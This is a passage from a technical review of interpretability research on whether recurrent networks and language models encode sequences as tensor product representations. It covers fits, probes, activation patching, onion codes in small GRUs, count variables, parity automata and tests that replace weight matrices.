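so a researcher can compute the change directly, without encoding the two middle lists. Zhang and McCoy tested 1,000 analogies for each network, replacing one to three positions at a time. They counted an analogy as correct if the nearest encoding among all the lists in the test belonged to the predicted list. Unlike many tests of word analogies, theirs did not exclude the input lists from the candidates. The networks' own encodings gave the right list 99.2% of the time, and changes computed from the formula did at least as well.

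**Linear probes.** A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies a hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant, for example to identify the third item of a list. Unbinding is also linear, so the formula implies a probe for each position j:

```
T   = W⁺ (h - b)       estimate the sum of bindings
f   = T u_j            unbind role j
score = F f            compare with each known filler
```

Here F is a matrix with one filler vector per row, and W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. An exact inverse is impossible in general, because the tensor product has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries and a GRU's hidden state has only 256. But 20 items in six positions give only 120 possible pairs, so the sums that occur span at most 120 dimensions, few enough to fit in the hidden state.

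Zhang and McCoy compared these constructed probes with probes trained in the usual way. For the GRUs, the percentages of correctly identified items were:

| Position | Copying, trained | Copying, constructed | Reversing, trained | Reversing, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 58.7 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 76.7 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 91.5 | 84.7 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
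| 5 | 94.3 | 86.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 6 | 95.0 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The constructed probes' scores mostly rise and fall with those of the trained probes. Guessing would give 5%, so even the lowest scores reflect real information. For the simple RNNs, trained probes were almost perfect at every position, and constructed probes scored at least 93%.

The weak positions are harder to explain. The reversing GRU's decoder outputs the first item correctly, even when given the fitted encoding, but a linear probe recovers that item only 59% of the time. Zhang and McCoy take this as a sign that the formula captures structure that linear probes miss. But exact unbinding is a linear probe, so a probe should have succeeded if the bindings were cleanly separable.

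In both tasks, the items the decoder outputs first are the easiest to read, which suggests a possible explanation. The terms for later outputs may be faint or overlap with the others, and the decoder may expose them step by step as it removes what it has already produced. Poorly trained probes may also have contributed. On the first item in the reversing LSTM, the constructed probe scored 75.6% and the trained one only 65.9%, which suggests that training had not found the best linear probe.

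**Activation patching.** Suppose a language model must complete "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the researcher replaces one of its activations with the corresponding one from a prompt about a linguist. If the activation encodes the subject, the model should now answer "linguist". Under the formula, the two activations differ only in the filler of one role:

```
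h_linguist = h_actor + W( (f_linguist - f_actor) ⊗ r_subject )
```

The researcher can therefore construct the replacement without running the second prompt. Zhang and McCoy did this at every layer and token position in three language models, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They measured how far the constructed activations and the copied ones each moved the output towards the second prompt's answer. The two sets of scores were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.9998. They did not patch any recurrent network. Their evidence for RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs comes from fits, analogies and probes, none of which changes what a decoder receives during an otherwise normal run.

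### Is each pair just a separate feature?

The results so far don't exclude the degenerate case in which every filler-role pair has its own unrelated vector. This case fits the linear representation hypothesis, a widely held view in interpretability research that hidden states are sums of vectors for individual concepts, or features. Each pair would then be one such feature.

This account predicts successful edits as well as the binding account does, because subtracting one feature and adding another requires only that the state be a sum. It also predicts the analogies, because the terms that must cancel are identical pairs. Even the constructed probes don't rule it out. They use the same filler vectors for every position, which Zhang and McCoy regard as a hint of shared structure, but with 64 numbers per filler and per role, W could still map each pair to an unrelated vector.

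Zhang and McCoy object that natural language would have far too many word-role combinations. That argument is weak for their list networks, whose 120 pairs would easily fit into 256 dimensions. The withheld-pair test is a better answer, and the letter GRUs of McCoy and colleagues had passed it.

The 2026 study ran the same test on its other networks. For larger numbers of withheld pairs, all the letter networks beat the random-placement baseline except the standard Transformers trained on interleaving. The full-stop vectors of all seven language models also did, as did GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. Where the test succeeds, at least part of the code for a pair must follow from its filler and its role. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the network may also have separate features for some pairs.

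Zhang and McCoy repeated the test on their recurrent networks, withholding one item from each of the six positions. The substitution accuracies on lists without and with withheld pairs were:

| Network | Copying, without | Copying, with | Reversing, without | Reversing, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LSTM | 100.0% | 96.3% | 99.9% | 94.6% |
| GRU | 99.9% | 82.3% | 100.0% | 91.0% |

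The lists in the "with" columns contain at least one withheld pair, and if they were drawn at random, about 88% contain exactly one. The random-placement baseline doesn't help for those lists. Given all six items and the places of five, a model could always place the sixth correctly, because only one place would be left. But a decomposition model can't do this if the missing pair has an unrelated vector, which is why it failed on the encoder built from random pair vectors. A score of 82% is therefore good evidence of shared structure, though well short of perfect.

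The simple RNN's codes were the most systematic of the three and the GRU's were the least, possibly because a GRU's gates depend on the current item as well as the old state. How strongly an item enters the state could then depend on the combination of item and position, which would add a part that no product of a filler and a role predicts.

### The encoder before the edit

Every edit to a recurrent network described here begins after the encoder has read its last input, so the edits can't show how the encoder built the state. They also don't show how the decoder extracts a filler, only that it responds as if it could extract one.

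Under the hand-written rules for SCAN, "jump" and "right" have roles 46 and 22 in the command "jump right", but roles 34 and 2 in "jump right twice". If the encoder's state after two words has the same form as its final encoding of the two-word command, then when the GRU reads "twice", it must move both earlier words to new roles and add a new binding in a single update. Soulos and colleagues proposed studying such updates by decomposing the state after each word, and said it was still unknown how the weights turn an input into a tensor product representation.

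## Recurrent networks that store information in other forms

Constituent surgery worked on recurrent networks whose states already fitted the formula well, but a related edit failed completely on some small GRUs. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) expected a GRU that memorises a sequence to keep each position's token in its own linear subspace, but their smallest networks had no such subspaces. They present this as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode every concept as a direction.

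### Three hypotheses about a repeating GRU

Csordás and colleagues trained five GRUs at each of six sizes on a million sequences. Each network read one to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30, then a start marker, and had to repeat the tokens in order. The same GRU did both the reading and the repeating, and at each output step it received the token it had just produced. The GRUs with 48 hidden units repeated 95% of the test sequences correctly, those with 64 units 97%, and the larger ones practically all.

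For each hypothesis, the researchers designed an edit to the state after the last input token. An edit succeeded only if the whole output matched the prediction.

Under the first hypothesis, each position in the sequence has its own subspace of the hidden state. The edit was a variant of distributed alignment search, which learns a swap between two runs. It rotated the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to one position or to none. For example, to produce 3 7 6 2, it could copy the subspaces for the first and third positions from a source run on 3 5 6 8 into a base run on 9 7 4 2.

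The second hypothesis is that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring tokens. Such pairs would suit a decoder that receives its own output as input, because it could match the latest token to the first member of a pair and output the second. Repeated tokens would make the match ambiguous, so the GRUs, which handle repeats, would need some further mechanism. The edit for this hypothesis swapped both pairs that contained the token to be changed.

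The third hypothesis has no subspaces for positions. Each token has one direction wherever it occurs, and its position determines only its magnitude. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. To replace token a with token b in position j, they computed

```
h' = h + s_j * (e_b - e_a)        where s_j = g γ^j + β j + c
```

The asterisk again means element-by-element multiplication. With the GRU frozen, training found a vector e for every token and the four vectors g, γ, β and c, which set the scale. The accuracies of the three edits were:

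| Hypothesis | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per pair of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude per position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The paper's introduction lists the 128-unit networks among those with a subspace for each position, but that edit worked on them only 1% of the time. Clear position subspaces appear only in networks with 512 units.

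The magnitude edit worked at every size, so its success does not show that a network uses only magnitudes. The evidence for that is the failure of the other two edits at 48 and 64 units. In principle, they could have failed because of the search, which finds only subspaces at right angles to one another. But a linear probe, which doesn't have this restriction, scored only 0.01 on the 64-unit GRUs, and a probe with a nonlinear layer scored 0.04. A third probe recovered the sequence with a score of 0.97 by identifying the strongest token, subtracting its scaled vector, and then looking for the next one.

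High scores from nonlinear methods call for some caution, because a flexible map may do part of the task itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), swaps between runs scored almost perfectly throughout the network's training when they used a nonlinear map, but followed the network's own accuracy more closely when they used a linear one. This concern applies more to the peeling probe, which contains a nonlinear classifier, than to the magnitude edit, which adds the same vector for a given replacement whatever else the state contains. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, so that the scale could not decay exponentially, the edit's accuracy fell from 87% to 21%.

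### Gates that close in turn or all together

Csordás and colleagues got the idea of onion representations from looking at the update gates. In the convention used here, a gate closes to new input as z approaches 1, which is the reverse of their definition.

In a GRU with 1,024 units, each dimension's gate closes abruptly at a fixed position in the sequence, regardless of the input. The dimension takes in each new token while its gate is open and keeps its contents after the gate closes. Dimensions whose gates close after the first token therefore store that token, those whose gates close after the second store the second, and so on. These groups of dimensions act as slots, as in the hand-built copying mechanism, but the GRU writes each new token into every slot that is still open, whereas the hand-built gate opens only the next free slot.

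As a result, the last token of a short list fills all the slots still open, so its code differs from that of the same token in the same position of a longer list. If the copying GRUs of McCoy and colleagues close their gates this way, that could be another reason bidirectional roles fitted them better than left-to-right ones.

In a GRU with 64 units, all the gates close together and gradually, so each token enters the state more weakly than the one before. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network to show how a decoder can use such a state. The network adds the first token's vector at full length, the second at 0.4 of its length, the third at 0.16, and so on. If the vectors are equally long, the later ones add up to a vector at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + ... = 0.67 times as long as the first, so a classifier can learn to pick out the first token. The network outputs this token, receives it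 back as input and subtracts it, leaving the second token strongest. All five trained copies of the toy network solved the task perfectly.

A ninth token would enter this toy network at less than a thousandth of full size, so numerical precision limits how much the network can store. The real GRUs worked even with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many dimensions hold redundant copies.

The gates of both the large and small networks start open, then close as the sequence goes on. Csordás and colleagues think this is why the magnitude edit also works on large networks. The edit has a separate decay rate for each dimension, so it can approximate gates that close at different times.

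### A role that is a single number

By the definition of a tensor product representation, a pure onion code is one. In such a code, the state for a list is

```
E = f_1 + γ f_2 + γ² f_3 + ...
```

where f_i is the vector of the i-th token. If the roles are vectors with only one number, r_1 = (1), r_2 = (γ), r_3 = (γ²), then f_i ⊗ r_i is just f_i times that number, and E is the sum of the bindings. The roles are even recursive, since each is the previous one multiplied by γ. But, being single numbers, they are not linearly independent.

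A list of two digits is enough to see the effect. With the fillers (1, 2) for 3 and (3, 1) for 7, and γ = 0.4, the four possible lists have these codes:

```
[3, 3] = (1.4, 2.8)
[3, 7] = (2.2, 2.4)
[7, 3] = (3.4, 1.8)
[7, 7] = (4.2, 1.4)
```

All four states differ, so the state determines the list. But unbinding the second digit would require a number u with 1 × u = 0 and 0.4 × u = 1, which is impossible. Even a linear classifier, which only has to name the digit, fails. The four states lie on a straight line in the order shown. A single cut through the middle separates lists that start with 3 from lists that start with 7, but no single cut can separate the two values of the second digit, because they alternate along the line (3, 7, 3, 7). The same happens for any two different fillers and any γ between 0 and 1, because changing either digit moves the state along the same direction.

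Peeling avoids this problem by making a nonlinear choice. The code for [3, 7] is closer to the filler for 3 than to the filler for 7. Subtracting the filler for 3 leaves (1.2, 0.4), which is 0.4 times the filler for 7.

Constituent surgery also works. Subtracting 0.4 × (3, 1) from the code for [3, 7] and adding 0.4 × (1, 2) gives (1.4, 2.8), the exact code for [3, 3]. Swapping position subspaces would fail because both positions vary along the same single direction.

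The magnitude edit of Csordás and colleagues is a form of constituent surgery. Its scale s_j is a vector with one number per dimension, and the elementwise product of a filler and a role is a linear map of their tensor product that keeps only the diagonal entries. The edit's success on the smallest GRUs is therefore evidence for the additive form. This is weaker evidence than a fit to the hidden states, because Csordás and colleagues trained the vectors to make the edits succeed. They also did not run a substitution test.

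Unlike independent roles, the onion code does not give direct access to every position. A decoder must remove the first two tokens to reach the third. Csordás and colleagues note that such a code works for output in the original or reverse order, but not as general storage.

The 2026 paper by McCoy and colleagues does not cite this work, but Zhang and McCoy respond to it. They accept it as evidence against a one-dimensional version of the linear representation hypothesis, but argue that tensor product representations can capture such structures. They support this with results from their own GRUs and LSTMs, in which linear probes missed some items. The algebra supports their argument, but their networks had 256 hidden units, so the results are not evidence about the small GRUs that lack position subspaces.

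Linear probes would also miss items in an onion code, so the probe results alone cannot rule out such a code in these networks. Fitting a decomposition model with one number per role would test for it. An earlier result counts against a pure onion code in a different network, a GRU with 60 units that reversed digit lists. Fitting that GRU took six numbers per role, when one would have been enough for a pure onion code.

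Onion codes also cannot explain the networks with two-way encoders and decoders. Positional roles would fit a pure onion code exactly, but no role scheme fitted these networks.

### Counts instead of lists

Some tasks require only a quantity from the sequence. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained GRUs and LSTMs to read 1 to 20 demonstration tokens and a trigger token, then produce one response token for each demonstration token, followed by an end marker. They excluded the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 from training. The networks they analysed were correct on over 99% of sequences.

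A simple program could solve this task with two variables, Count and Phase. Count goes up with each demonstration token and down with each response token, and Phase records whether the trigger has appeared. Another program keeps separate counts for the two phases and stops when they match. Grant and colleagues tested both by swapping the values in subspaces between runs. If a subspace holds Count, copying its value from another run should change how many response tokens the network still produces.

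In the main version of the task, with three kinds of demonstration token and a different response token, the first program matched the recurrent networks better. A plot of one GRU's states along their two main directions of variation is consistent with this. The state moves along a line during the demonstration, jumps sideways at the trigger and then moves back along a parallel line.

If the steps along these lines are equal, the formula also describes this code. Each demonstration token adds a vector v, each response token subtracts v, and the trigger adds the sideways jump. This is a bag-of-words representation in which the three kinds of demonstration token have nearly the same filler. It doesn't record their order, which the task doesn't require.

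The variables are less discrete than those of a program. Swaps failed more often when the counts were larger and when the old and new values were further apart. Failure rates rose fairly smoothly, so Grant and colleagues call the variables graded, or symbol-like. They compare the pattern to human number judgements, which also get worse for larger numbers. Practice may be one cause, because a network passes through the small counts on its way to every large one. The data used to find the subspaces also contained more small counts, so some of the effect may come from the method.

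Graded values are compatible with the tensor product formula itself. McCoy and colleagues point out that it allows continuous fillers, although they have fitted only discrete ones. But a researcher who assumes 20 separate number symbols would miss that neighbouring counts behave alike.

The results also depended on the choice of subspace. In an LSTM with 20 units, two individual units closely tracked the count, but swapping both gave the predicted output only 40% of the time. Swapping a single learned direction, which could involve all the units, raised this to 83%.

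The results were much harder to interpret when the demonstration and response tokens were identical. In that version of the task, swaps between subspaces at right angles did poorly on the GRUs. Allowing other angles raised the accuracy above 95% for Count and Phase, but also for the two separate counts of the rival program. Count is the difference between those two counts, so a linear map can convert one description into the other, and a high score no longer shows which program the network follows. The more flexible method did not fit every program this well, reaching only 72% for another program on the main version and 89% on the version with identical tokens.

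### Parity and merged states

A finite automaton is a simple symbolic machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. An automaton that decides whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones needs only two states, and it switches between them at every 1. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied how a recurrent network comes to behave like such a machine. They trained an ungated network of 100 units on all bit strings up to length 10.

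Van Rossem and Saxe treated the hidden state after each string as a state of an automaton, and counted two strings as leading to the same state when their vectors coincided. As the network learned the training data, this automaton grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each string. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once a finite number remained, the network could handle strings of any length, and they tested it on strings of up to 10,000 bits.

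Here the input bits do not survive as a sum of fillers bound to positions. To see why, take four strings of equal length that differ only in two places, where they have 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose that the strings with even parity all lead to the same vector A, and those with odd parity to B. If the rest of each string contains an even number of ones, then 00 and 11 lead to A, and 01 and 10 to B. Under left-to-right, right-to-left or bidirectional roles, a tensor product representation would have to satisfy

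```
E(00) - E(01) + E(11) = E(10)
A     - B     + A     = B
```

so A and B would be equal, and no decoder could tell even from odd. Fully merged parity states are therefore a real counterexample to the idea that a recurrent state always encodes its input as a tensor product representation with positional roles. This is a stronger exception than the onion code, which keeps the additive form.

Describing the result as a representation with one role, "parity", and two fillers, "even" and "odd", would be trivial, because any two vectors fit that description. The parity network is not a counterexample to McCoy and colleagues' hypothesis, which concerns tasks that require a network to represent structure. A parity network needs to keep only one bit of information about its input.

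### Capacity, task and training

The small repeating GRUs had 270 token-position pairs to represent and as few as 48 dimensions. Csordás and colleagues suggest that an onion code helps because it needs only 30 directions, one for each token. Capacity alone cannot explain their results, however. They also trained GRUs that received a blank token at every output step instead of their own previous output. The edit that assumes one subspace per position then succeeded in much smaller networks:

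| Input during output | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous output | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Blank token | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 128 units, the same architecture on almost the same task went from 1% to 100%. At 64 units, the edit for pairs of tokens reached 95% on the blank-token networks, and a linear probe scored 0.89. So 64 dimensions are enough for a code that is mostly linear. (At 48 units no edit exceeded 24% on these networks, so the comparison tells us little about the smallest size.)

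Peeling requires the decoder to remove each token after producing it, which is easy when feedback supplies that token as input. Without feedback, an onion code is much harder to use. The decoders in the 2018 experiments on digit lists also did not receive their previous outputs, which may help to explain why a reversing GRU with only 60 units had roles that needed six dimensions.

Grant and colleagues also found that wider GRUs had more cleanly separable number variables. They suspect that extra dimensions make two variables more likely to lie at right angles. Both they and Csordás and colleagues found that small networks could do the task well even when an edit that assumed separate subspaces did badly.

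For parity, the form of the code also depends on training. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging of states by gradient descent. If two strings should lead to the same output and the network gets only one of them right, moving the state that gives the wrong output towards the other reduces the error, because nearby states give similar outputs. Two states can merge only if they require the same outputs after every possible continuation. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met this condition.

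Their simplified theory adds a second condition, which is roughly

```
C < N × G^(n - m)
```

N is the number of continuations in the training data, m is the length of the shorter string, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G is a factor below 1 that falls with the size of the initial weights, and C depends on the architecture. Merging therefore requires enough data and small enough initial weights, and long strings merge more easily than short ones. Some states for short strings can stay separate even though the task does not require it.

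With too little data or larger initial weights, the same network could fit every training string and still keep a separate state for each. Its accuracy on those strings would be the same either way, so detecting the difference would require examining its hidden states or testing it on longer strings.

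## Looking for fillers and roles in the weights

Fits and edits describe a network's hidden states, but different weights can produce the same states. For example, one dimension of a GRU's hidden state can go from 0.5 to 0.35 with an update gate of 0.9 and a candidate of -1, or with a gate of 0.5 and a candidate of 0.2. Similarly, a slot can keep its digit because the gate stays near 1, or because the gate is near 0 and W_hn rebuilds the same digit in the candidate. A decomposition model would find the same fillers and roles in both networks, but only the first network needs W_hz to pick out the free slot.

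Inspecting W_hz directly may not answer the question either. Suppose the states of a GRU with 256 units occupy only 120 dimensions. What W_hz does to the other 136 never affects the output, so training doesn't push that part of the matrix toward any particular form. The matrix could do exactly what the hypothesis requires on every state that occurs and still look nothing like the hand-built one. To test the weights, a researcher has to find coordinates that reveal the relevant part, or replace the matrix and run the network again.

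Researchers were tracing symbols through a network's processing before the decomposition model existed. The first search for learned role-filler codes that McCoy and colleagues know of is Monner and Reggia's *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* (2013). Monner and Reggia were responding to a 2009 claim that a network had learned to behave systematically without implementing a symbol system. They suspected that such networks may implement one. They analysed how a simplified LSTM builds and processes its codes, but their reasoning depended on the details of that architecture, so it is hard to apply to other networks.

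### Fitting every hidden state

Yedetore and Kim trained GRUs to copy and reverse sequences, then fitted a decomposition model to the hidden state after every element, not just the last. For the list 3, 7, 6, the decomposition model must match the states after 3, after 3 and 7, and after all three digits.

If the encoder reads no end marker, its state after 3 and 7 is the same whether or not a 6 follows. Each intermediate state is then also the final encoding of a shorter list, so the new fit covers the same kind of state as before, but with a different mix of lengths. Random lists are mostly long, whereas in this fit every six-digit list contributes one state of each length.

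Consecutive states also let a researcher ask how one turns into the next. Ordinary bidirectional roles are no help with this, because lists of two and three elements have no roles in common. The multiplied recursive scheme does connect them:

```
after 3, 7:      3 ⊗ uR   +  7 ⊗ Lu
after 3, 7, 6:   3 ⊗ uR²  +  7 ⊗ LuR  +  6 ⊗ L²u
```

Multiplying both old roles by R and adding one new binding turns the first state into the second. The same rule applies to every later step, so a description of the states also describes the update.

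Yedetore and Kim report that recursive schemes can approximate the hidden states "almost perfectly" on both tasks, and that the multiplied bidirectional scheme fitted best. How much this shows depends on the size of u, L and R, which the poster's text does not give. For lists of up to three elements, three-by-three matrices are enough to remove the restriction altogether. Let u have a single 1 in its top left corner, let L move every row down by one, and let R move every column to the right by one:

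```
u = [1 0 0]     Lu = [0 0 0]     LuR = [0 0 0]
    [0 0 0]          [1 0 0]           [0 1 0]
    [0 0 0]          [0 0 0]           [0 0 0]
```

Each role now has its own entry, and the linear map W that follows can turn these entries into any role vectors. With matrices this large, the multiplied scheme can reproduce every other positional scheme, so in principle it should never fit worse. A good fit would be more informative if the matrices were smaller than the longest list, or if the fitted scheme also predicted the states for longer lists.

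The success of a bidirectional scheme on copying can be consistent with Yedetore and Kim's hypothesis for that task, which uses left-to-right roles. If R is 0.95 times the identity matrix, the scheme describes fixed slots whose contents fade by 5% at every step, as they would with a slightly leaky gate.

### Replacing the gate's matrix

Yedetore and Kim hypothesize that, for copying, W_hz acts as the operator S, which finds the next free role. To test this, they built a replacement for W_hz from tensor product representations, using the fillers and roles that the decomposition model had found. They put this matrix into the encoder, ran the encoder, and passed the result to the decoder.

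In this test the encoder has to build the encoding with the replacement matrix in place, unlike in the substitution tests on hidden states. If the encoder starts from a state of zeros, the matrix has no effect on the first element, because W_hz then multiplies a vector of zeros, but it acts at the other five steps of a six-element list. An error in a gate at the second element would change the state that determines the gates at the third, so small errors could build up.

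Yedetore and Kim report that the multiplied recursive scheme "performs well" in this test. If so, a matrix with filler-role structure can replace a learned one while a GRU processes a list. None of the fits or edits to recurrent networks showed this, because they all left the encoder's weights unchanged.

The result covers only one of the encoder's six weight matrices and one of the two tasks. Yedetore and Kim report no test of W_hn for reversal, where it would have to carry out the operator P. They also report no test of the decoder's weights, so it is still unknown how the decoder unbinds a filler.

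### The standing of the result

This evidence comes from a poster that Yedetore's CV lists at NENLP, a regional meeting on natural language processing in New England, in April 2025. The CV also lists two related talks, in February 2025 and February 2026, but no paper based on the poster. A search found no later paper or thesis.

The poster presents its results in charts, and its text gives no accuracies for the fits or the replacement, so we cannot tell whether "performs well" means nearly perfect copying or something noticeably worse. The text also omits how many networks Yedetore and Kim trained, how large the networks were, and how the other role schemes did in the weight test.

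The text also omits the formula for the replacement matrix. Yedetore and Kim call it an approximation of W_hz. They may have calculated it from the fillers and roles alone, or they may have fitted additional parameters to bring it close to the learned matrix. The first method would be a much stricter test of the hypothesis.

The poster's overview describes the networks' processing mechanisms as explicitly referring to recursive tensor product representations. Its conclusion is more cautious, describing the processing as a function of these representations "at least sometimes". The reported experiment can support only the more cautious claim.

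### Stored memories in ungated networks

Karuvally and colleagues examined the weights of simpler networks, which have no gates and update their state with a single recurrent matrix, W_hh. Their starting point is a model of episodic memory, the recall of past experiences in sequence. They show that the update of an ungated network has the same form as a step of recall if one splits its matrix into three parts:

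```
W_hh = Ξ Φ Ξ†
```

The columns of Ξ are the stored memories. Ξ† measures how much of each memory the current state contains, Φ determines which memories those lead to at the next step, and Ξ turns the result back into a hidden state. In most models of this kind, the memories are fixed patterns, such as the scenes of a past event. Karuvally and colleagues instead let the input set the amount of each memory, so that a group of memories can hold any input vector. Such a group, which they call a variable memory, functions as a slot.

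The states in their theory fit Smolensky's formula, although the theory does not use it. The filler is the input vector, the role is the slot that holds it, and Ξ corresponds to the linear map W. When the task is to repeat a sequence, Φ is the operator P from the reversal hypothesis, with the roles arranged in a circle.

The split into three parts is not unique. Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023) point out in a shorter workshop paper, *Episodic Memory Theory of Recurrent Neural Networks*, that each choice of memories gives a different Φ for the same learned matrix. Only the eigenvalues stay the same, so their main test compares those.

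### What the eigenvalues establish

In each of the four tasks, the network first reads a series of vectors whose entries are all -1 or 1, then receives only zeros and must continue the series by a fixed linear rule. In the first task, repeat copy, the next vector is the one from eight steps earlier. In the second, compose copy, it is a combination of earlier vectors.

Karuvally and colleagues trained networks of two sizes from 20 random starting points, with different penalties on large weights. The table gives the average error in the eigenvalues' angles, followed by accuracy on the task. A dash means the learned matrix had a different rank from the theoretical one, so they could not calculate an error.

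| Task | 64 units, no penalty | 64 units, penalty 0.001 | 128 units, no penalty | 128 units, penalty 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat copy | –, 0.97 | –, 0.88 | 0.0005, 1.00 | –, 0.93 |
| Compose copy | 0.0075, 1.00 | –, 0.85 | 0.0055, 0.98 | 0.0031, 0.98 |
| Third task | 0.0026, 1.00 | 0.0010, 0.97 | 0.0031, 0.98 | 0.0005, 1.00 |
| Fourth task | 0.0112, 0.94 | 0.0011, 1.00 | 0.0022, 1.00 | 0.0006, 1.00 |

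With a penalty of 0.1, every network scored 0.50, which is chance level when each entry has two possible values. If the errors are in radians, the largest in the table is about 0.6 degrees. Neighbouring eigenvalues in repeat copy are 45 degrees apart, so the agreement is close wherever a comparison was possible.

Karuvally and colleagues conclude that networks with enough dimensions tend to converge on the theoretical solution. Repeat copy with 128 units and a small penalty on large weights is an exception, because the ranks did not match even though the theoretical solution needs only 64 dimensions. The penalty evidently matters too, and the researchers acknowledge that a high one can push a network towards nonlinear codes.

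The agreement is also weaker evidence for slots than it appears, because the rule that continues the series is linear. In repeat copy, the outputs of a linear network must return to their starting values after eight steps, whatever the inputs were. This repetition alone requires the predicted eigenvalues, so any linear network that solves the task has them, whether or not we describe its memory as slots.

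The match does show that the trained networks solve the task in a nearly linear way, although tanh would allow many other solutions. But the comparison ignores the size of the eigenvalues, and many trained networks had eigenvalues larger than 1. These would make the state of a linear network grow without limit, so the trained networks relied on tanh to keep it within bounds. Networks with larger eigenvalues usually continued the series correctly for longer.

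### Making the slots visible

To find the slots, Karuvally and colleagues began with the matrix that produces the output. The directions it reads define one slot. Multiplying these directions by W_hh gives the directions that slot's contents move to at the next step, which define the neighbouring slot. Repeating this yields all the slots. Karuvally and colleagues then removed components that die out over time and rewrote W_hh in the coordinates defined by the slots.

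For repeat copy, the rewritten matrix shows each slot copying its contents to the next. This is largely true by construction, because the method defines each slot as the place where W_hh sends the contents of another. In the trained networks, the contents of the last slot also returned to the first, which the method does not guarantee.

Karuvally and colleagues also examined the hidden states of a network given the digits 3, 1, 4, 1 as binary vectors. The states showed no recognisable pattern in the ordinary coordinates. In the slot coordinates, the first input appeared in one slot while most other slots stayed near zero, and it moved to another slot as the next input arrived. Once all the slots were full, their contents kept circulating and the network read them out one at a time. This is direct evidence that the network learned a matrix that moves fillers from role to role.

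The method did not work on every network that learned the task. One network had to store 16 vectors of five binary numbers each, or 80 bits. The theoretical solution has five eigenvalues at each of 16 angles, but the learned matrix had only three or four at each angle, with 63 in total large enough to preserve information over time. Karuvally and colleagues infer that the network had compressed the 80 bits into 63 dimensions with a nonlinear code. Converting its hidden states to slot coordinates did not make them readable. Like the small GRUs without position subspaces, this network does the task, but a method that assumes linear slots fails on it.

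The theory also explains little about how an input gets into its slot. In compose copy, the network has to write each new vector while suppressing the rule, which would otherwise combine slots that are not yet full. Karuvally and colleagues found no single linear form for the input matrix that would do both, so their longer paper proposes none. They suggest that changing particular entries of the rewritten matrix could repair a network, but they report no experiment that tests this or puts the theoretical matrix into a trained network.

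Their study and the poster therefore examine different operations with different methods. Karuvally and colleagues read a shift of roles from the recurrent matrix of ungated networks, while Yedetore and Kim replaced the matrix that should find a free role in a GRU.

### Adding and subtracting whole networks

Compositional structure in weights can also refer to relations between whole networks. In *Additive Analogies Reveal Compositional Structure in Neural Network Weights*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2025) join all the parameters of a trained network into one vector, which represents the function the network computes. They apply the arithmetic familiar from word vectors, where king - man + woman is close to queen. They report that adding and subtracting these network vectors can produce networks with new functions.

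As a hypothetical example, one could take the weights of a network that copies digits, subtract those of one that reverses digits, and add those of one that reverses letters. If the analogy held, the result would copy letters. The published account is a one-page abstract that names no tasks or architectures and gives no success rates.

In practice, the arithmetic requires that the networks' units correspond. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes its parameter vector but not its function, so adding the parameters of two networks with different orderings would generally produce nonsense. When the arithmetic works, it relates the functions of several networks by recombining whole tasks or aspects of them. A network could be part of such an analogy even if none of its matrices binds a filler to a role.

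## What replacing a weight matrix can and cannot show

Yedetore and Kim report success in replacing W_hz. The natural explanation is that the trained matrix finds the next free role, as the copying hypothesis requires. The GRU might also have kept working because the replacement was flexible enough to imitate any matrix, because the gates tolerate large errors, or because copying hardly depends on W_hz. A few extra runs of the same network can test most of these alternatives.

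### Fixing the vectors in advance

The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to factor a matrix, expresses any 64-by-64 matrix as a sum of at most 64 outer products. A researcher who can choose the fillers and roles freely can therefore write any W_hz in filler-role form, even one full of random numbers. The success of such a replacement would not be evidence that the network implements symbolic structure.

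The researcher must therefore take the fillers and roles from the decomposition of the hidden states, as Yedetore and Kim did, but this is not sufficient. In a GRU with 64 units that copies lists of up to six digits, for example, W_hz affects the outcome only when the state already contains one to five digits. Under left-to-right roles, these states are sums of vectors for 50 digit-position pairs, plus a constant. If the 50 vectors are linearly independent, a matrix can map them to any 50 outputs. The researcher could keep the vectors fixed and choose the outputs to match those of the trained W_hz. This replacement would contain 50 × 64 = 3,200 fitted numbers and would work whatever W_hz computes.

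The copying hypothesis is much more restrictive. The next free position doesn't depend on which digits fill the earlier ones, so all ten digits in a given position must produce the same output. That leaves 5 × 64 = 320 numbers to fit. If the researcher also derives the outputs from the roles, as in the hand-built matrix, only the overall scale c remains to be chosen. A successful replacement is stronger evidence when the researcher fits fewer numbers to the trained matrix.

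### Matrices that differ where no state goes

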